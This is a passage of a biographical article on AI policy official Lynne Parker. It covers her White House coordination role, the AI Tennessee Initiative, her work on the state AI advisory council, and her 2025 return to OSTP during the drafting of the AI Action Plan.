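Parker objected to China's use of AI to repress people and suppress opinions. She thought that China's advantage was its huge supply of data. In response, she wanted democracies to pool their data using privacy-enhancing technology, which lets researchers learn from sensitive records without exposing the people in them. She also recognized that criminals and hostile governments could use AI for hacking, and said that US agencies should keep to their published principles in response. Reilly's account of the talk does not cover the long-term control problem in the 2016 plan.

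### Criticism of the coordination model

Some critics thought the government needed a coordinator with much higher rank. The National Security Commission on AI, an expert panel created by Congress, wanted a technology council chaired by the vice president and managed by a new presidential assistant. The council would handle matters that fell between existing White House offices, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Begins Deliberating Final Report, Keeps Recommendation For White House Leadership*. In 2023 a second panel asked for a similar council, HSToday reported.

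Parker's remarks at Brookings contain a partial reply. She favored regulation by sector because the risks of AI depend on how people use it, and that is a reason to leave decisions with agencies that know their fields. A medical regulator can judge an AI tool that reads X-rays better than a White House council can. But this argument doesn't settle who should decide when two White House offices disagree, which was the commission's concern.

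The second panel was the National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress had created in the same law as NAIIO. Parker's office was helping to form it in late 2021. The committee's *NIST NAIAC Report Year 1* (2023) lists 26 members, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg. They supported the coordination model but complained that the White House was neglecting it. They urged the president to fill vacant AI posts, beginning with the NAIIO directorship, according to JD Supra's *How Can the US Do Better with AI*. They also urged that the office get enough money to do its job. Akin Gump's *NIST NAIAC Issues Draft Recommendations on AI Policy Issues* reported that the committee again asked for full staffing in its later draft advice to the Trump administration.

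When Parker left, an OSTP spokesperson told FedScoop that Congress meant experts to join the office for brief periods because they bring current knowledge of fast-changing fields. This is a fair defense of turnover, but it does not explain why the post was vacant the following year.

The model also depends on agencies doing what the White House asks. Five months after the May 2021 deadline for plans on regulating AI, Parker said that some agencies had submitted theirs and others were still working on them. She could not penalize the late agencies, but said the White House was continuing to help, particularly where an agency dealt with riskier uses.

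### Departure in August 2022

Parker announced on LinkedIn in August 2022 that she was leaving that week. OSTP praised her work to widen researchers' access to AI resources. By her own count, which FedScoop quoted, she had served six years, two at NSF (2015–2016) and four at the White House (2018–2022). Federal News Network reported seven, apparently counting straight through from 2015, which would include more than a year and a half when her main job was in Tennessee.

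Sources differ on which presidents Parker served. She worked at NSF under Obama and at the White House under Trump and Biden, so "three administrations" is right for her federal service as a whole. MeriTalk correctly names only Trump and Biden for the White House. VentureBeat places her at OSTP under Obama too, but she was an NSF official when she worked on the 2016 plan. ETEC counts three administrations at the White House alone, which is correct only if it includes her return under Trump in 2025. Reilly wrote that she became director of NAIIO under Biden, but Trump's White House had appointed her eight days before Biden took office.

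Her detail to OSTP was over after four years, and she went back to Knoxville in time for the new academic year.

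## The AI Tennessee Initiative and the 2025 return to the White House

In September 2022, Parker began a new job at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, to start the AI Tennessee Initiative, a program to expand AI research, teaching and use across the state. She became an associate vice chancellor responsible for the campus's AI research and education (Smith, 2022, *White House, UT alum returns to Rocky Top*). In 2023, she told Tennessee Tech that the state had "a lot of pockets of excellence" in AI but no one with a big-picture view of how they could work together. She had faced much the same problem in Washington, but with federal agencies instead of universities and companies.

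The initiative's goal was to make Tennessee a national and global leader in the "data-intensive knowledge economy." The phrase is so broad that it would be hard to show whether the state had succeeded.

### Research, computing and courses

Parker described the initiative's first year in an October 2023 talk, *Accelerating AI's Positive Impact through Transdisciplinary & Regional Research Collaboration*. The university had committed five years of funding to hire professors in seven groups, each spanning several disciplines. Six of the groups involved AI:

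- basic AI research
- AI for science and engineering
- automated transportation and smart roads
- farming and forestry that adapt to the climate
- genetics and data analysis for food security
- the links between genes, environment and health

The university also spent $1 million on computers for AI. After researchers explained their needs at a campus symposium in May 2023, it chose eight Dell servers, each with four H100s, then Nvidia's latest AI chip. The 32 chips can support many academic projects, but companies were already training their leading models on thousands. Parker's NAIRR task force had wanted a national supply of computing to narrow that gap.

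Parker also listed two NSF grants among the initiative's activities. One gave $1 million to a statewide coalition on the future of transportation. The other gave $18 million to a center that uses AI to design new materials, including some for quantum devices and extreme environments. The initiative probably deserves only part of the credit for the larger grant, because researchers usually spend a year or more applying for a center of that size and NSF announced this one nine months after Parker arrived.

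In the fall of 2023 the university began offering AI 101, a course open to students in any field. It has no prerequisites and uses tools that require no programming. More technical courses followed in the spring. Parker then wanted students to be able to combine any major with a degree in "Applied AI," according to *Lynne Parker plans to level up Tennessee's approach to artificial intelligence* (Biefeldt, 2024). A marketing student, for example, could study how AI might improve marketing. Parker hoped to start the degree in the fall of 2024.

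The university joined with aiEDU, a nonprofit that supplies AI lessons and scholarships for teachers. The plan was to train teachers and then, from the spring of 2024, try out the lessons in Title I schools, which serve many low-income families.

Most of the figures Parker gave measure money spent or planned. Counts of students who passed the courses, or teachers who later used the lessons, would be better evidence of results, but in October 2023 it was too early for most of these counts.

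She also promoted the initiative outside Knoxville. In September 2023 she gave a seminar at East Tennessee State University on how that university could contribute to the initiative and benefit from it, according to ETSU (2023). She also gave a free public lecture, "AI Unveiled," in Oak Ridge for the Friends of Oak Ridge National Laboratory (FORNL). The think tank CNAS made her an adjunct senior fellow in its technology and national security program.

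### Her views on jobs

The university hired the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) to study AI's effect on Tennessee's economy in the summer of 2023. BCG counted job advertisements that asked for AI skills:

| Year | Tennessee | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 161 | 24,034 |
| 2020 | 184 | 25,099 |
| 2021 | 270 | 35,275 |
| 2022 | 443 | 40,058 |
| Average growth per year | 40% | 19% |

Parker presented these figures as a sign of rapid growth, which they are, but Tennessee started from very little. Even in 2022, the state had about 2 percent of the country's population but only about 1.1 percent of its AI advertisements.

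She also said that AI would "augment or replace" more than 500,000 jobs in Tennessee. According to a note on her slide, the estimate covers jobs in which AI could make workers more efficient. It doesn't separate the jobs AI would help with from those it would eliminate, so it isn't a forecast of unemployment. A slide shown to Tennessee's AI council in 2024 cites the same BCG study for the claim that AI will affect 40 percent of the state's jobs, while 500,000 is closer to 15 percent.

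When people asked Parker whether AI would take their jobs, she said it wouldn't, but someone who knew how to use AI would. She took the idea from the economist Richard Baldwin, whom she quoted in her talk. It is good advice for one worker but less reassuring for a whole occupation, because if one person with AI can do the work of three, the other two may lose their jobs even if they have learned to use it.

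Parker's slides were less comforting than her answer. They included predictions that chatbots would leave only complex cases to customer service staff and that self-driving trucks would arrive in six to ten years. They also included a more hopeful figure from Goldman Sachs, that 60 percent of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

To help the state's economy, she wanted to start with industries in which Tennessee was already strong. She told Biefeldt that manufacturing and transportation had to adopt AI or the state would risk losing its competitive edge. She did not discuss deepfakes or surveillance in that interview, in her 2023 talk or in her conversation with Tennessee Tech.

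### The state AI council and retirement

In May 2024 Governor Bill Lee signed a law creating a 24-member council to advise Tennessee on AI. Parker's term on the council began on June 25, and the governor could end it at any time, according to her appointment record from the Tennessee Secretary of State.

At the first meeting, on August 6, she introduced the other members to AI and its risks. According to the minutes in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Status Report to the General Assembly* (2025), she said AI might automate 30 percent of current job hours by 2027. The consulting firm McKinsey had published a similar estimate for 2030, so Parker or the person taking the minutes may have had the year wrong.

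Parker chaired the Outcomes subcommittee. Its charter covered AI's benefits, risks and limits, as well as threats to the state's infrastructure, but she narrowed the work to how state departments use AI. Her examples, in slides for the November meeting reproduced in the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *State of Tennessee Artificial Intelligence (AI) Advisory Council Meeting* (2024), included spotting possible fraud, making websites usable for people with disabilities, and combining information from several departments.

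She then asked the council to have every department list the AI systems it was using, and the members agreed. Trump's December 2020 order had required the same of federal agencies. Such a list can help officials find risky or duplicate systems if departments recognize and report what they have. Parker suggested a deadline of March 3, 2025, but the council later scheduled the list for June 1. She had returned to Washington by then, and her vice chair, Commissioner Carter Lawrence, reported for the subcommittee in January.

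Parker had already retired from the university when the council first met, since the August minutes list her as an associate vice chancellor emeritus. On September 6, the University of Tennessee, Knoxville (2024) announced Vasileios Maroulas as director of the initiative, which Parker had run for about two years.

### Back to the White House

On December 22, 2024, Trump named Parker executive director of PCAST and counselor to the director of OSTP. *Trump Names Nominees for OSTP and DOD R&D* (McKenzie, 2024) lists the announcement among several he made on Truth Social that weekend. He chose Michael Kratsios, her former boss, as OSTP director. The Association of Public and Land-grant Universities welcomed both choices, Physics World reported, though analysts thought the new administration might favor technology over scientific research.

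Lara Campbell held the PCAST position under Biden, as the minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) show, although Physics World also called it new. Parker's other title, counselor, usually means a senior adviser without a staff or program to manage.

Parker started in January 2025 and also became OSTP's principal deputy director. As second in command, she helped run the whole office, including its work unrelated to AI.

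The Senate did not confirm Kratsios until March 25, so OSTP had no confirmed director for the administration's first two months. It is unclear who formally led it during that time. Under federal law, the top deputy normally becomes acting head when such a post is vacant, so Parker is the most likely person.

### The AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The public comment period ended on March 15, before Kratsios took office. In the White House's February announcement, Parker described the plan as a first step toward securing American dominance in AI and said that OSTP looked forward to using the public's ideas. In 2021, when she worked for Biden, she had put more emphasis on public trust and cooperation among democracies.

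The White House received more than 10,000 comments and published the plan on July 23, according to the House Science Committee. Its three parts cover speeding up innovation, building data centers and other infrastructure, and diplomacy and security.

Parker's share in writing the plan is hard to establish. Trump's order gave the job to his science adviser, his AI adviser David Sacks and his national security adviser. The committee credits OSTP as a whole with leading the work, and at a hearing in January 2026 a member credited the office "under Director Kratsios's leadership," according to a transcript from Tech Policy Press. MeriTalk reported that Dean Ball, an adviser on AI at OSTP, "played a large role" in developing the plan. Ball arrived in mid-April, a month after the comment period closed. Parker was the office's second-ranking official throughout, so she very likely helped collect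 the comments and supervise the drafting, but that does not mean she devised any particular policy.

The plan has more in common with her earlier work than its language of "winning the race" might suggest:

| Subject | Earlier documents Parker worked on | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AI | Research on explaining AI decisions (2016) | Research on how AI systems work internally |
| Human control | Research on keeping very capable systems in line with human values (2016) | Research on keeping AI systems under human control |
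| Attacks on AI | Research on protecting systems (2016) | Research on resisting attacks, and better federal responses to AI incidents |
| Weapons | No program to test AI models for weapons risks | Government tests of whether advanced models add to chemical, biological or nuclear threats |
| Fairness | Agencies should protect fairness when they regulate AI (2020) | Remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from a federal guide to AI risks |
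| Regulation | Avoid needless rules, and consider alternatives such as sandboxes (2020) | Set up regional sandboxes |

The biggest addition in the 2025 plan is testing particular models for dangerous abilities. The plan assigns this to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Biden administration founded as the AI Safety Institute. The 2016 plan was about research funding and came out years before chatbots could answer detailed questions about weapons, so there was less reason to propose such tests. The 2025 plan also calls for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus.

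The plan departs most from the earlier documents in its treatment of fairness. It also recommends taking misinformation and climate change out of the risk guide. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and "ideological neutrality." The main concern of the 2025 measures is political bias in AI, rather than the unfair discrimination that the earlier guidance treated as a risk to control.

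The plan also includes two of Parker's older projects. It recommends that OSTP update the national research plan she first helped lead in 2016, for which NSF had already asked the public for ideas in April 2025. It also recommends making NAIRR sustainable over the long term. She may have argued for both, but Kratsios had worked with her on AI research policy during Trump's first term and had his own reasons to continue it.

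### A council without members

Trump had relaunched PCAST by executive order on the same day that he ordered the AI plan. The order allowed up to 24 members from universities, companies and government, with Trump's science adviser and AI adviser as co-chairs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership*. Trump appointed no members for 14 months, so PCAST had none during Parker's entire time as executive director, and her practical work in 2025 was at OSTP.

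In February 2026, members of Congress complained to Kratsios and Sacks that there was no recent public record of PCAST's members or progress. In their letter, published by Rep. Foushee's office (2026), they pointed out that OSTP's list of its 2025 achievements did not mention the council.

Trump named the first 13 PCAST members on March 25, 2026, seven months after Parker left. Nearly all were current or former heads of technology companies, and only one was a university scientist, compared with eight of the 15 members in Trump's first term (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, questioned in *Trump Appoints Tech Moguls to PCAST* how people with so little experience in research or policy could do the job. OSTP called the members the nation's "foremost luminaries in science and technology," Fortune (2026) reported,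 and the White House said it would add more soon.

### Departure and afterward

Parker announced in August 2025 that she was leaving OSTP. She wrote on LinkedIn that she had come back with one goal, to help the office "hit the ground running," and that her part of the mission was complete. Ball announced the same week that he was leaving to rejoin a think tank. MeriTalk reported both departures without suggesting a connection. Both came soon after the plan was released, which was a natural time to leave.

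Parker listed national initiatives in AI innovation and education, faster progress on drones, and a "gold standard" for science among the achievements of her seven months. ExecutiveGov's *OSTP Principal Deputy Director Lynne Parker Announces Retirement* adds hypersonic technology, nuclear policy and strategic partnerships. Trump signed orders on AI education, nuclear power, scientific standards and drones between April and June 2025, so her list closely follows his agenda. She credited the results to her colleagues' work.

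The education order is the closest to her work in Tennessee. It created the Presidential AI Challenge, a national competition for students and teachers, and a task force to coordinate federal work on AI education. The competition opened for applications in August, the month she left.

As of April 2026, the White House had not announced a new executive director for PCAST, according to FABBS.

Parker has kept some connection with public policy in retirement. The agenda for the Tennessee AI Advisory Council's *Public Meeting* (2025) on November 17 included 15 minutes for her to present the AI Action Plan to her former colleagues. She was not on the council's membership list in April 2026, when one of the seats for outside members was vacant.
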